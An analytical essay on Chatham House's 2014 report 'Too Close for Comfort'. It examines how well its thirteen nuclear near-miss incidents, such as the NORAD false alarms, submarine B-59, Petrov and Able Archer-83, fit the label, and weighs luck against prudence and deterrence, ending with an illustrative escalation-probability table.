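# Chatham House's "Too Close for Comfort": Near Nuclear Use, Luck, and Reasoning About AI Risk

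## The report and what it counts as near nuclear use

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The usual explanation is nuclear deterrence, in which a state threatens to retaliate with nuclear weapons and its rivals hold back because they believe the threat. In April 2014 Chatham House, a London institute for the study of international affairs, published *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014). The report describes thirteen incidents since 1962 in which, by its account, nuclear weapons came close to being used through error or misjudgment. It concludes that such use was more likely than most people had supposed, and that luck and the judgment of a few individuals had helped to prevent it. Writers on artificial intelligence now cite several of these incidents, so it matters what the report counted as near nuclear use and how well each incident fits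 that description.

Patricia Lewis, a nuclear physicist by training, directed Chatham House's research on international security. Heather Williams was a research fellow there, Sasan Aghlani a research assistant, and Benoît Pelopidas a lecturer in international relations at the University of Bristol. The governments of Switzerland and Austria supported the project. Its background was a new series of conferences on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons. Norway held the first in Oslo in March 2013, and Mexico held the next in early 2014, with 146 states present. The delegates discussed what a detonation does to people and whether anyone could help the survivors. A study of near misses added the question of how likely a detonation is. According to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals 13 'disturbing' nuclear near-misses*, the report's findings also went before a UN committee in New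 York that was preparing a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Early warning and false alarms

Several of the incidents began in an early-warning system, the satellites, radars and computers meant to detect a missile attack in time to respond. By the early 1960s, American radars could give about fifteen minutes' notice of missiles from the Soviet Union, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers from the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. Satellites that detect the hot plume of a launch later extended this to 25 or 30 minutes, but a missile from a submarine near the coast left only three to seven. A president might retaliate against an attack that never took place, because waiting for certainty risks losing the missiles and the chain of command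 needed to fire them.

That second outcome would be inadvertent use, in which nuclear weapons are used because of error, false information or a misreading of the opponent rather than a considered plan to start a nuclear war. Its most obvious trigger is a false warning of attack. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported them as missiles. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, national security adviser Brzezinski (1978) told President Jimmy Carter that this radar system had given seven false alarms since 1960.

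### The selection rule

Lewis and colleagues set out to study cases in which nuclear use "was contemplated and nearly occurred owing to misjudgment and misperception". The definition of near nuclear use therefore has two parts. Somebody must have had use in mind, and a mistake must have brought it close. These are the thirteen incidents, with the causes that the authors assign:

| Date | Incident | State | Cause |
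|---|---|---|---|
| October 1962 | Operation Anadyr (submarines near Cuba) | Soviet Union | Miscommunication |
| 27 October 1962 | British nuclear forces in the Cuban missile crisis | United Kingdom | Conflict escalation |
| 27 October 1962 | "Black Saturday" (U-2 spy plane astray over Soviet territory) | United States | Conflict escalation, miscommunication |
| 22 November 1962 (doubtful) | Penkovsky false warning | Soviet Union | Espionage |
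| October 1973 | Arab–Israeli war | Israel | Conflict escalation |
| 9 November 1979 | NORAD exercise tape | United States | Test scenario taken for an attack |
| 3 June 1980 | NORAD computer chip | United States | Faulty chip |
| 25 September 1983 | Serpukhov-15 (satellite warning centre) | Soviet Union | Technical error |
| 7–11 November 1983 | Able Archer-83 (NATO exercise) | Soviet Union, United States | Exercise misread as a possible attack |
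| 18–21 August 1991 | Failed coup | Soviet Union | Loss of command and control |
| 25 January 1995 | Black Brant | Russia | Research rocket taken for a missile |
| May–June 1999 | Kargil crisis (fighting in Kashmir) | India, Pakistan | Conflict escalation |
| December 2001–October 2002 | Kashmir standoff (after an attack on India's parliament) | India, Pakistan | Conflict escalation |

*Too Close for Comfort* presents its list of incidents as partial, since governments keep much of the record secret. The count is not fixed either. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016), written for general readers, lists twelve incidents.

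Lewis and colleagues left out accidents with the weapons themselves, such as the one at Damascus, Arkansas, and cases of missing bomb material. They also left out Dien Bien Phu, the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954, although the United States may have considered giving the French nuclear weapons at the time. They excluded the Berlin crisis of 1961 because they thought each side had deliberately raised the stakes as a hedge against the other, without misperceiving anything. They wanted to study prudent judgment, their term for a decision that recognises what is unknown and holds back, even against orders or protocol. Several of the cases they included would fail the test they used to exclude Berlin.

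The same chapter also covers events it calls "sloppy practices". On 30 August 2007, ground staff at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. Three separate checks should have caught the error, but nobody carried them out properly. The crew flew to Louisiana without knowing they were carrying nuclear weapons, which were missing for 36 hours. In February 2009, a British and a French submarine, both carrying nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic. The French defence ministry at first blamed a container. Lewis and colleagues concede that, as far as anyone knows, the collision could not have set off a nuclear weapon. Such episodes support the narrower claim that organisations in charge of nuclear weapons overestimate their own control, but they do not belong in a count of near uses.

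### The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980

The clearest cases for a newcomer are the false alarms at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attack. It worked from inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado and passed its warnings to the Pentagon's command centre and to Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

On 9 November 1979 the screens at all three places showed a Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles on the way according to papers that the National Security Archive published later. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that, unlike earlier glitches, this one showed operators the pattern they would expect of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile fields. Ten fighters took off, and so did the airborne command post, the aircraft from which a president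 would direct a nuclear war, without the president or the defense secretary on board. Staff then checked the radars, which had detected no missiles. Senator Charles Percy, who was at NORAD, remembered about six minutes in which "panic broke out".

The press reported that somebody had put the wrong tape into a computer, and Lewis and colleagues repeat a version of this. According to the National Security Archive, however, software that simulated a Soviet attack was running in a test and got into the live warning display by a route that NORAD could never reproduce. Carter's staff were baffled. In the State Department's *National Security Policy*, a volume of documents from the period, Brzezinski's deputy calls the Pentagon's explanation an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball", and Carter complains that he should have heard about the matter immediately. Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a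 tremendous danger" in *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter* (1979).

The next fault lasted longer. NORAD's computers constantly sent the other centres routine messages giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero. In late May 1980, a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. According to the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the first error, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and the staff dismissed it.

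Just before 2:30 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later. About two minutes after the first reading, the duty controller sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. Then 2,020 land-based missiles appeared. Some minutes later the Pentagon's screens filled up too, and the duty officer there opened a conference call between the command centres. By then everyone on the line thought the data was false. He still raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference, the second of three levels, apparently to close the matter formally, which launched an airborne command post of the Pacific forces. NORAD's formal assessment was "no", and the call ended about half an hour after the first reading. The error came back on 6 June while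 NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault, and bomber crews started their engines again, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

The false alarm on 3 June led to a Threat Assessment Conference, in which the president did not take part. According to a notification chart published by the National Security Archive, if NORAD had rated its confidence in the attack as medium or high, the call would have become a Missile Attack Conference at once and the president would have been brought in. One wrong assessment would therefore have led to a telephone call to Carter, who would then have had to decide how to respond. Officers stopped the alarm by comparing a display with the sensors behind it, as their job required. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew told the secretary of state that there was no serious risk, because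 the computer served only as a burglar alarm. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, was less reassured, because people would have been more nervous if the same error had occurred during a crisis or alongside a real Soviet missile test.

In one account, the alarms came much closer to nuclear use. Robert Gates, a White House aide under Carter and later defense secretary, wrote that William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, woke Brzezinski with a call at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. Odom called again to report 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. This is the best evidence in either case that somebody with influence contemplated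 nuclear use, but the sources disagree about when it happened. Lewis and colleagues date the calls to 3 June 1980 in their chapter of cases but to 1979 in their findings. The National Security Archive dated them to 9 November 1979 in its 2012 collection, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dated them to June 1980.

June is the more likely date. The figures in the story are close to the 200, 220 and 2,020 missiles on the June displays, not the 1,400 of November. Odom also wrote on 3 June that he had monitored the conference call "last night" and found it eerie. Carter complained after the November alarm that nobody had told him, which would be strange if Brzezinski had come within a minute of calling him. However, Gates, who heard the story from Brzezinski, blamed exercise tapes, which fits only November. He may have combined two nights, or even three, since Odom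 received another false warning at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

### Cases that fit less well

The British alert of 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, involved no false information. Bomber crews sat in armed aircraft for some hours that afternoon, ready to take off within five minutes, and 59 of the 60 Thor missiles in Britain stood at fifteen minutes' readiness. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan, who had remarked earlier that mobilisation had sometimes caused war, told his military chiefs to do nothing conspicuous and refused to disperse the bombers to other airfields. Historians disagree about how much ministers knew of what Bomber Command was doing. The next step was an order to take off, and nobody seems to have been close to giving it. There was a real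 danger in how Moscow might have interpreted the preparations, but *Too Close for Comfort* left out Berlin because of the same kind of mutual hedging.

Oleg Penkovsky was a Soviet intelligence officer who spied for Britain and the United States. To warn of an imminent Soviet attack, he was to telephone twice, a minute apart, and blow three short breaths into the receiver each time. When the calls came, Gervase Cowell, the head of the British intelligence station in Moscow, guessed that the Soviets had caught Penkovsky and broken his code, and told nobody in London or Washington. Cowell's judgment was prudent, but his silence cannot have been the only thing that prevented a war, because Penkovsky's American handler also received the signal and passed it on. The handler's superiors made further checks, the Soviets caught and expelled an American diplomat, and the account mentions no nuclear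 alert. The date of the incident is also uncertain. Lewis and colleagues list it in their table under 22 November 1962, but their narrative puts Penkovsky's arrest on 22 October and gives no day for the calls. The table may give the day of the arrest with the wrong month.

Israeli leaders certainly contemplated nuclear use in 1973, at least as a display. In the first days of the October war, with Israeli forces under heavy attack, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan asked Prime Minister Golda Meir to let the head of the nuclear agency prepare a "nuclear demonstration". She refused, and an adviser urged her to tell the agency head herself in case Dayan did not. This account comes mainly from the adviser's aide, Arnan Azaryahu, who spoke to the historian Avner Cohen decades later. Meir's refusal ended the matter when preparations for a demonstration were one step away and an attack on a city was several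 steps further. The episode did not involve a misread signal. Lewis and colleagues also mention that Israel assembled two or three nuclear devices on the eve of the 1967 war, which went further than anything Dayan obtained, but their report has no separate entry for 1967.

In the Soviet coup of August 1991, by contrast, control failed, but there is no sign that anyone thought of using the weapons. The plotters took President Mikhail Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase, one of three through which leaders could authorise a launch. The defence minister, who was one of the plotters, already held another. Nuclear forces went to a higher state of readiness. The plotters could have authorised retaliation, but whether they could have ordered a first strike is disputed. The officers in command of the nuclear forces said afterwards that there had been no danger, and the journalist David Hoffman doubts that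 they would have obeyed the plotters. The episode would have become a near use only if a second event, such as a false alarm, had occurred during the three days of the coup.

Kargil is the strongest of the harder cases. In May 1999 Indian intelligence found Pakistani troops and militants on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. The planners in Pakistan had assumed that their new nuclear arsenal would keep India's response small, but India launched air strikes. Pakistan's foreign secretary said his country would "not hesitate to use any weapon in its arsenal". Bruce Riedel, an adviser to President Bill Clinton, reports that Clinton asked Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif whether he knew that his own military was preparing nuclear weapons. Sharif later said he had not known and blamed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who replied that Sharif had known all about the incursion. Each had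 reason to blame the other, since Musharraf overthrew Sharif that October. If Riedel is right, the crisis involved a miscalculation, an explicit threat and physical preparation, and Clinton's mediation ended it before anyone learned what the next step would have been.

Lewis and colleagues report no comparable preparation during the 2001–02 standoff. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, the two countries kept a million soldiers at high readiness for ten months. Musharraf, by then president, would not rule out using nuclear weapons first. India's defence minister reasoned that Pakistan would never dare, because an exchange would destroy Pakistan but kill only part of India's population. American diplomats persuaded both sides to back down. The two countries were one step from a conventional war and further than that from nuclear use.

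### The five recommendations

Lewis and colleagues want to abolish nuclear weapons in the long run. In the meantime, they ask governments to take five measures, which suit the false alarms better than the cases involving Kashmir or Israel.

The first measures are meant to give leaders more time to decide. States could take missiles off the alert that allows launch within minutes, store warheads apart from missiles, and promise not to use nuclear weapons first. *Too Close for Comfort* acknowledges that this would reduce readiness. Odom was an early supporter of the idea inside the White House. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, written just after the June 1980 alarms, he argued that the president should be able to respond at a time of his choosing and "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". He proposed a command system that could survive an attack, rather than disarmament.

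The second request is for confidence-building measures between rival states, such as regular meetings of their officers and exchanges of information about nuclear doctrine. The third is to avoid large military exercises in tense periods. The reasons include Able Archer-83 and Brasstacks, a 1986–87 exercise in which India massed 400,000 troops within a hundred miles of the Pakistani border without fully notifying Pakistan.

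The fourth proposal is to bring more people into nuclear decisions, perhaps through a "nuclear jury" that includes elected representatives. This is harder to reconcile with the cases. Lewis and colleagues count it as an advantage that a larger group takes longer to act. But Cowell helped by telling nobody, and they think the Soviet officer at Serpukhov-15 who reported a missile warning as false did too. They admit that their findings conflict here. A larger group would do little for a duty officer who has four minutes to decide, but it might have restrained Dayan, who according to Azaryahu waited until the chief of staff had left the room before making his request.

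Training is the last of the five. States no longer test nuclear weapons as they once did, and fewer of the people in charge of the weapons have any direct sense of what an explosion does. "Too Close for Comfort" recommends teaching those effects to military, scientific and political staff, and adding courses in good judgment, including how to listen to one's own intuition.

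## Whether luck prevented nuclear use

Lewis and colleagues propose courses in judgment because of how they explain the outcome of these incidents. In their view the systems failed and a few people made up for it. Lewis and colleagues never set the argument out formally, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Since 1962, states have several times come close to using nuclear weapons by mistake.
2. The controls in place, such as warning systems, standing orders and hotlines, did not prevent it.
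3. Individuals did, often against protocol.
4. Nothing guaranteed that such individuals would be there.
5. Deterrence alone therefore does not explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945.

One sound case of luck preventing nuclear use would be enough to show that deterrence was not the only thing that prevented it, though deterrence may still have been the main one. Showing that the world has survived largely by luck would take several such cases. Lewis and colleagues move between these two claims, writing that deterrence is "not the only plausible explanation", but also that the world "has been lucky".

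Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, said that both sides had "lucked out". Hatfield compares this remark with one by a later defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, who attributed the outcome of the Cold War to resolve and courage. Luck here means the part of a good outcome that the controls and intentions of those in charge do not explain. By this definition, it is luck when a false warning goes no further because the usual officer happened to be off that night, but not when a safety switch keeps a bomb from exploding.

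Lewis and colleagues argue that prudent judgment, rather than trained judgment, prevented nuclear use. An operator who works correctly through a checklist shows trained judgment, and the organisation that trained the operator can take the credit. They describe prudent judgment as a practical form of wisdom, an idea they trace to Machiavelli and Guicciardini, and deny that it is a raw gut feeling. This distinction is in tension with their proposal for courses. If training can produce prudent judgment, a military could make it one of its controls, and its presence at the right moment would no longer be luck.

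### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four submarines with nuclear torpedoes towards Cuba. They arrived in the week the American naval blockade began. If depth charges ruptured the hull, or if the boat came under fire on the surface, a captain could fire a nuclear torpedo without asking Moscow. On three of the boats, the captain and the political officer had to agree to fire, while B-59 required the agreement of three senior officers.

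Washington told Moscow that US ships would drop practice depth charges to make submarines surface, but nobody told the submarines' crews. When the charges went off around B-59, Captain Valentin Savitsky could not reach the General Staff and thought war might already have started. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, he shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all." Vasili Arkhipov, the second captain, persuaded him to wait for instructions. Orlov thought the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, had helped. The submarine sent a sonar signal and surfaced.

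If Orlov was right about Maslennikov, Savitsky may have been outnumbered from the start. In the simpler, popular version, told in Nautilus for example, the two other senior officers wanted to fire and Arkhipov vetoed it.

There are other reasons to doubt how close B-59 came to firing. The account of Savitsky's outburst rests on Orlov's memory, in a Russian book published forty years later. Lewis and colleagues quote the outburst but no order to fire. Neither condition for firing without Moscow's permission seems to have applied, since the hull held and the boat was under water. Visible preparations could also be for show. On B-130, one of the other boats, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his crew to ready the torpedoes mainly because he feared his political officer would report him for reluctance.

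The episode was still dangerous. A captain who believes that war has begun may not interpret his orders strictly, and nobody in Moscow could have stopped him. B-59 is good evidence that a mistake led an officer with a nuclear weapon to consider using it. But it gives little support to the idea that individuals succeeded where controls had failed, because the orders required three officers to agree, and Arkhipov broke no rule by withholding his agreement. It was lucky that the extra requirement applied on B-59, since two men could have authorised a launch on the other three boats.

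### Serpukhov-15

On the night of 25 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering a supervisor's shift at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the system reported five incoming American missiles. Protocol required him to pass the warning on at once, because the leadership would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. Petrov reported a false alarm instead. Under Soviet doctrine, a first strike was expected to be far larger than five missiles, and the system could not pick out the missiles' trails. He had to wait another 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. He later suggested that sunlight reflected from the earth had triggered the satellite's warning.

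Lewis and colleagues regard Petrov's decision as prudent judgment, and they think his scientific background let him analyse the data in a way that regular operators could not. Petrov admitted that he had not been certain. His case fits their claim about chance better than any other, since on most nights someone else would have been on duty.

It lacks evidence of what would have happened if Petrov had passed the warning on. Lewis and colleagues concede that somebody higher up might have reached the same conclusion. The historian Simon Miles goes further in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), writing that the General Staff accepted Petrov's report straightaway. He argues that if commanders had lived in fear of a surprise attack, they would have challenged an officer who dismissed the alarm so quickly. In *Article Review 1024*, a review of Miles's work, Torigian (2021) suggests that Soviet officers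 may have distrusted their warning system because they thought an attack politically unlikely. If so, Torigian adds, the incident is more informative about the stability of a nuclear crisis than the Able Archer exercise held six weeks later.

Miles's inference is weaker than it looks. Accepting a report of "false alarm" from the warning centre doesn't require an officer to overrule anything, but one who hears "attack confirmed", with ten minutes to go, has to find his own reasons for doubt. There is some reason to think Petrov's superiors would have found them. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet general who worked on nuclear command, described the warning technology as unreliable and false alarms as frequent. Frequent false alarms create more chances for a fatal mistake, but they also make people distrust the warning system. Petrov did depart from protocol, and he was on duty partly by chance, but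 nobody has shown that he was the last person who could have stopped a launch.

### Able Archer-83

NATO held Able Archer-83 from 7 to 11 November 1983 to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO answered with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities and then an all-out attack. Relations were already bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was working on a project called RYaN to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. Soviet planners had themselves used exercises as cover for real operations.

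The story of a near war comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He recalled that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent an urgent telegram reporting an alert at American bases. No such alert had taken place, and Gordievsky concluded that the Soviet leadership feared a countdown to war. Some Soviet air units in Eastern Europe did raise their readiness. Lewis and colleagues credit Gordievsky with alerting the West to Soviet fears. They also report that General Andrian Danilevich, who served on the Soviet General Staff, denied there had been a "war scare" at headquarters and said nobody there believed a nuclear strike was imminent.

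Miles has since checked the story against the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies and found little to support it. The main published accounts of Soviet panic trace back to Gordievsky, and no copy of his telegram has turned up. RYaN, which supposedly raised the alarm, was a research project on using computers to analyse intelligence. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German colleagues that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. The services did not settle RYaN's list of 292 warning signs until 1986. Gordievsky later said that Soviet intelligence professionals had not taken the system seriously.

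East German planners knew the script of the exercise in advance and noted that it did not reflect how NATO saw the actual situation. A Czechoslovak intelligence report covered the exercise in little more than a page. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers monitored NATO's circuits for releasing nuclear weapons and believed they would recognise a real order.

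The Soviet leadership behaved as if nothing had happened. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had met in emergency session the day after the airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic business. The Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use. Ending it then is hard to reconcile with a fear that the exercise was hiding an attack.

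Several details in *Too Close for Comfort* also need correcting. Lewis and colleagues write that Margaret Thatcher took part in the exercise, but Miles found no evidence of this, and Thatcher's engagement diary shows two days in Bonn and ordinary meetings. They also mention that the chief of the Soviet General Staff may have moved to a wartime bunker on 2 November. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter to the journal *Survival*, cites an American after-action report to dispute the claim that the exercise began on that date. If the chief did move then, he did so five days before Able Archer began, although other NATO exercises were already under way.

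The best evidence on the other side comes from American sources. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw Warsaw Pact forces raise their alert and advised against raising American readiness. He later became convinced that war had been close. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", though it admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge. Perroots's decision is a better example of prudent judgment than the decisions Lewis and colleagues name for this case, but whether it prevented anything depends on whether the Soviet side was afraid.

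Miles's evidence is also limited, because much of the Soviet record is still closed and retired generals have reasons to deny that they panicked. But Danilevich's denial is no longer the only evidence, and the documents from Eastern Europe agree with it. Able Archer probably doesn't belong on a list of near uses. It also gives little support to the case against luck, since, as Torigian points out, a routine exercise that alarmed nobody at the top is a poor test of how frightened leaders behave.

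### The Black Brant rocket

The last of the four cases took place in peacetime. On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a four-stage Black Brant rocket to study the northern lights. The Norwegian foreign ministry had written to Russia and other neighbours in December with the launch period and expected landing zone. The message apparently never reached the radar operators at Olenegorsk, and the rocket looked on their screens like an American Trident missile launched from a submarine. Russian officers considered that a single missile, though it made little sense as a first strike, might be meant to explode high up and disable their detection systems before a larger attack.

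Within minutes an aide brought President Boris Yeltsin one of the three nuclear briefcases. Yeltsin spent several minutes on the telephone with Mikhail Kolesnikov, the chief of the General Staff, while they followed the rocket's path. It became clear that the rocket would land outside Russia.

Lewis and colleagues call this a case of mistaken identity in which the warning equipment worked properly. An avoidable communication failure had put a nuclear decision before President Yeltsin. But the case gives little support to the rest of their argument. Nobody disobeyed an order, the warning went up the chain of command as the rules required, and the people at the top waited for better information. Lewis and colleagues do not report that anyone advised Yeltsin to launch. Chance mattered in another way, because the alarm came when Russia had little reason to expect an attack.

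The case is also relevant to the Petrov incident, because a warning reached the leadership in Moscow and nobody ordered a launch. That doesn't establish what an ailing Yuri Andropov would have done in September 1983, when he would have had less time and was far more suspicious of Washington.

### The reply from Tertrais

The French strategic analyst Bruno Tertrais rejects the argument that luck prevented nuclear use. In *"On the Brink"—Really?*, Tertrais (2017) examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents since 1945. He concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been responsible, prudent and careful. He judged that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

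This set of episodes is much larger than the thirteen that Lewis and colleagues examined, and much of the argument's strength comes from that breadth. One careful officer may be luck, but if nearly everybody was careful across 49 episodes, care begins to look like a regular feature of the people who hold these posts. Separating crises from technical incidents is also useful, because the danger in a crisis depends on how far a leader moved towards nuclear use, and in a false alarm on how many more people would have had to believe it before anyone fired. Black Brant and the NORAD alarms look less dangerous by the second measure. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, takes a similar view and suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

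Tertrais's conclusion has two weak points. First, he allows for rare exceptions, and a single exception involving nuclear weapons could be catastrophic. Second, a cautious national leader cannot control a submarine that has lost radio contact. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev could both have acted carefully on the day Savitsky lost his temper aboard B-59. That makes B-59 the hardest of the four cases for Tertrais, even if Savitsky never came close to firing.

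In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote *Too Close for Comfort*, reviews research on the limits of predicting and controlling nuclear crises and examines three ways people have failed to learn from them. He argues that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself a danger. He takes France as his main example because some of the sources of overconfidence are especially marked there. He also worries about the loss of memory, since the last senior official with first-hand experience of the Cuban missile crisis had died.

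If Pelopidas is right, a finding like Tertrais's is risky even where it is accurate, because governments that take a long run of careful conduct as proof of control may stop being careful. But to show that their confidence is mistaken, and not just risky, Pelopidas needs the cases, and two of the four are weaker evidence than they seemed in 2014.

His later work moves away from single incidents. Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, Luck, and Scholarly Responsibility at the End of the World(s)*, defines nuclear luck, which he says policymakers and military leaders have long acknowledged but scholars have left out of their explanations. He adds that scholarship is biased towards survival, a problem of inference that goes well beyond these four cases. In a paper on nuclear decision-making, Chatham House (2022) accepts that there is "a great deal of debate" about which episodes were close calls, but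 still credits human judgment with frequently averting disaster.

### Luck or safeguard

Tertrais and Pelopidas disagree about some facts, but they would still have much of their dispute if they agreed on all of them. Both could accept that Petrov doubted the alarm, that he had good reasons, and that no procedure required him to act on them. Tertrais could still count this as another example of a careful person in charge of nuclear weapons, while Pelopidas would see an outcome that the system had not ensured.

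One way to decide between luck and prudence is to ask whether another person in the same post would have done the same. If most officers would have hesitated because of their training, experience of faulty equipment or horror of nuclear war, prudence was a working but unwritten safeguard. The outcome was luck if only an unusual officer would have hesitated.

The four cases give mixed evidence about luck. On B-59, two officers of the same navy in the same stifling submarine reacted in opposite ways, so the navy could not count on every officer to be prudent. The rule requiring agreement made that variation safer, since one cautious officer could hold back the others. At Serpukhov-15, the General Staff quickly accepted Petrov's judgment, which suggests that he was not unusual in having doubts. In the Black Brant case, at least two people at the top were willing to wait. Able Archer adds little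 evidence, because probably no one had to resist an urge to strike.

Defense Priorities sets out the view that nuclear war is unlikely precisely because everyone is terrified of it. That fear can influence officers as well as presidents. Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, doubted the alarm partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and leave the other side able to retaliate, which is the logic of deterrence. If fear of nuclear war produced such prudence, it is harder to treat prudence as a rival to deterrence in explaining why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. Lewis and colleagues argue that deterrence also produces the danger, because it relies on taking risks, and that states that practise it should expect near uses.

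Past luck may also reduce later risk, because experiences of nuclear luck can make decision-makers more careful, as Kalanyos finds in *What Luck Has to Do With It*. Ronald Reagan believed that Soviet leaders had feared an attack in 1983, and according to Torigian this was partly why he sought a steadier relationship with Moscow. He was probably wrong about Able Archer, but the belief still made him more cautious.

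This kind of caution depends on memory and circumstances. Wheeler and Williams argue in *Surviving the Unmanageable* that Cold War methods of managing crises have become fragile, now that there are more nuclear rivals and technology is changing quickly. Habits that officers in two rival militaries formed over several decades may not exist in a newer nuclear state, and nobody can inspect them the way they would inspect a lock on a warhead. The B-59 incident suggests that requiring several people to agree before a launch is a partial remedy, because it gives a prudent person the right to refuse, even though it cannot make anyone prudent.

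## What near misses say about probability

Even if historians settled every dispute about B-59 and Serpukhov-15, nobody would know how likely nuclear use was then or is now. Lewis and colleagues use the standard formula risk = probability × consequence. A nuclear explosion in a city would do so much harm that even a small probability of one makes the risk high.

"Too Close for Comfort" qualifies its formula for risk, probability times consequences, in a footnote quoting a 1981 paper by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick. Multiplying the two terms hides the difference between a rare catastrophe and a likelier, smaller one. A 1% chance of a million deaths and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a billion deaths both come to 10,000 expected deaths, but few governments would treat them as the same problem. Kaplan and Garrick wanted a curve giving the probability of each level of damage, and a family of curves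 to communicate the risk fully. Nuclear war needs this treatment more than most dangers. James Scouras, who studies the risk that deterrence will fail, points out that some nuclear wars would kill 10,000 people or fewer and others a billion or more (Scouras, in *Reflections*).

Lewis and colleagues' main conclusion hardly depends on the probability. They write that the risk is not small "whatever the probability", given the consequences. One convincing case would then be enough, since it would show that the probability is above zero. But governments have to choose between measures that reduce one danger and increase another. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) gives the example of alert levels. Keeping missiles ready to launch may deter a deliberate attack, but it makes a mistaken launch more likely. A government needs some idea of both probabilities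 to choose an alert level.

### Higher than whose expectation?

Lewis and colleagues write that one can say "with certainty" that the probability of nuclear use was "higher than expected", but also that nobody will ever be able to quantify exactly how close the world came. These statements are compatible, since one can know that a probability was higher than expected without knowing its exact value. However, Lewis and colleagues never say whose expectation they mean.

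The closest thing to a benchmark in "Too Close for Comfort" is a 1955 proposal from a US Army office. It set out acceptable yearly odds of a weapon exploding by accident inside the United States: 1 in 100,000 for a hydrogen bomb and 1 in 125 for an atomic bomb. These figures describe what the Army would tolerate, which may differ from what it expected. They also concern accidents with the weapons themselves, which "Too Close for Comfort" leaves out of its cases.

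A weaker version of the claim is defensible. Anyone who assumed that warning systems do not fail should raise their estimate of the risk after reading about the NORAD false alarms, but someone who already expected frequent false alarms might reasonably lower theirs after learning how the officers handled them.

Lewis and colleagues write that nobody can say whether the risk of near misses has increased, because nobody has a complete list of them. The Taipei Times reported that they believed the risk of catastrophic accidents was higher than previously thought and "appears to be rising", but they had written that the *perceived* risk was shifting upwards. Some of their reasons concern changes in the world, such as new nuclear states in tense regions. Others concern what researchers had learned. They had uncovered more near misses and revised their estimates of fire and famine after a nuclear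 explosion. Learning about an old incident can raise the estimate of what the risk was all along, but it doesn't show that the risk has grown.

### Thirteen incidents, worked through

The risk of nuclear use depends heavily on the escalation probability, q, which is the chance that an incident of a given kind ends in nuclear use. Nobody has measured q. If n incidents are independent and have the same q, the chance that none of them ends in nuclear use is (1 − q)^n. Thirteen incidents from 1962 to 2014 average about 0.25 a year, so the annual risk is about 0.25q. The values of q in this table are illustrations, and Lewis and colleagues do not estimate q.

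| q | Chance of no use in 13 incidents | Annual risk | Chance of at least one use in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88% | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 51% | 1.25% | 12% |
| 10% | 25% | 2.5% | 22% |
| 20% | 5.5% | 5% | 39% |

The ten-year figures use a formula that Baum and colleagues explain. If events happen at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − exp(−λt). Getting through thirteen incidents would have been unremarkable if q were 1%, but the chance of doing so would have been only one in eighteen if q were 20%.

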